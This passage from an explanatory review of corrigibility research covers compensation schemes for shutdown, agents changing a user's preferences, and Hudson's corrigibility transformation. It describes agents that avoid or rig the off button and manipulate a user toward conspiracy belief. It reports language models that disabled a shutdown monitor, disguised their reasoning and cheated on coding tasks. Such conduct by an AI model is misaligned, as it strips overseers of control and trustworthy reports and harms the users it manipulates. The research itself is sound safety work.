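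The correction may not last, either. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which would give the agent a small reason to keep the correction.

Other objections concern when designers calculate the compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version that gives an agent, when it shuts down, the reward it would have expected to receive from the moment it reached the off button. The agent may still avoid the button if it expects more reward elsewhere. Giving it the reward it would receive by avoiding shutdown altogether might solve this.

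*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates a different failure, in which an agent builds a small arm that presses the button if the agent loses a bet. Suppose the bet gives the agent an even chance of making 20 cars or none, for an average of 10. To make the agent indifferent to the button, the designers credit it with the 10 cars it expected before the bet if the button is pressed. With the arm, the average rises to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, so the compensation gives the agent a reason to have the button pressed when it loses.

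### Wants that the agent cannot affect

Everitt and colleagues discuss two designs that let an agent plan for a change without giving it a reason to cause one. In the first, the agent treats what its user wants as a hidden fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid, the agent goes straight to the user to find out whether to collect rocks or diamonds. It has no reason to falsify the evidence, since that would make it less likely to learn the truth. But it might press the user too hard for information, or ignore a correct instruction because it wrongly considers the user unreliable.

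In the other design, the agent uses the reward function it would have had under a fixed, safe policy. For example, a designer could value water by how thirsty a robot would have become while walking at a steady pace. The robot would fill its bottle, because a steady walk also leads to thirst, and it would gain nothing by disabling its sensor. But if an accident made it much thirstier than the steady walk would, its score would not reflect the extra thirst. Everitt and colleagues note that, more generally, the agent may ignore a real update that would not have happened under the safe policy.

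Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a related method that makes the reward depend on events the agent cannot influence. They base the wristband robot's drink reward only on the rare cases in which a human checks someone's identification. The robot cannot affect who is checked or how old they are, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. *Human Control* (2023) reports that another variant, causal indifference, removes the agent's incentive to influence a shutdown instruction but, unlike utility indifference, still gives it a reason to be ready for one.

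### When a person's preferences change

An AI system may also be able to change the preferences of the person it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would like them if he became a believer. The first one the system shows him is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth 100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, three steps are enough to make converting him worthwhile, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change.

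Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this only if he started out as a sceptic. If he started as a believer and later changed his mind, the system would have a reason to change it back. The ignorant agent may avoid this if Bob's reversal updates the agent's reward, because it would then score its plans by his new preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count and find that every rule either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many cases. Their most cautious rule allows the system to act only if the result would be no worse than doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could have. In Bob's case, this rule prevents the system from acting at all.

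Bodily needs are easier to handle than Bob's case in one respect, because a designer can check whether a robot ran out of charge but cannot similarly measure whether Bob was right to change his mind. If the designer chose the right rule for the battery, that rule can therefore stay fixed while the charge varies.

### Recent attempts to make agents accept changes

Sometimes the rule itself is wrong, and the operator has to change it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to make almost any goal corrigible, meaning that an agent pursuing the goal has no incentive to avoid changes sent through an approved channel. The method first lets the agent refuse any change without penalty, so the agent gains nothing by blocking one in some other way. It then scores every action as if the agent had refused the change, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

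With a bonus of 0.1, the agent facing the switch from diamonds to rocks has four options:

| Action | Refuse the switch | Accept the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Collect diamonds straight away | 10 | 10.1 |
| Spend a step blocking the switch | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent collects diamonds and accepts the switch. It aims only for the highest immediate score, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so changing its goal afterwards cannot raise the score. Hudson proves that, under certain assumptions, no other corrigible goal does better by the standard of the original goal. In practice, the method also requires that blocking a change in other ways leave the agent worse off, because otherwise the method gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

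Hudson tested the transformation in a grid where two kinds of square could shut the agent down on its way to a target. One kind used an approved channel and the other did not, and the agent was supposed to disable only the unapproved kind. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, while those trained with four other methods almost never did. In a second grid, where some actions triggered a change of goal, giving agents a large bonus for accepting changes worked about as well overall as the transformation, but it sometimes led them to ignore nearby rewards and seek out changes.

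Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When the prompt also described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. With that prompt, the models accepted oversight but still cheated 92.2% of the time. The experiment did not train the transformed goal into the models, and they may only have been following an instruction to accept shutdown.

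*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead uses five separate scores in strict order of priority. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, low impact and, last, success at the task. Under this ordering, no number of diamonds could make up for blocking the operator, whereas in an ordinary weighted sum nine diamonds would outweigh a penalty of 5. The approach still depends on learning an accurate measure of each value, and an agent that misjudged what counted as deference would give that mistaken measure the highest priority.

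Hudson's agent scores its actions as if its original goal will continue, so it would not build a cart before its goal switches to rocks. It could still prepare for thirst if the designer made water level part of the state, rated it by a fixed rule, and applied the transformation to that rule. The agent would then fill its bottle in advance and let the operator change how important water is.
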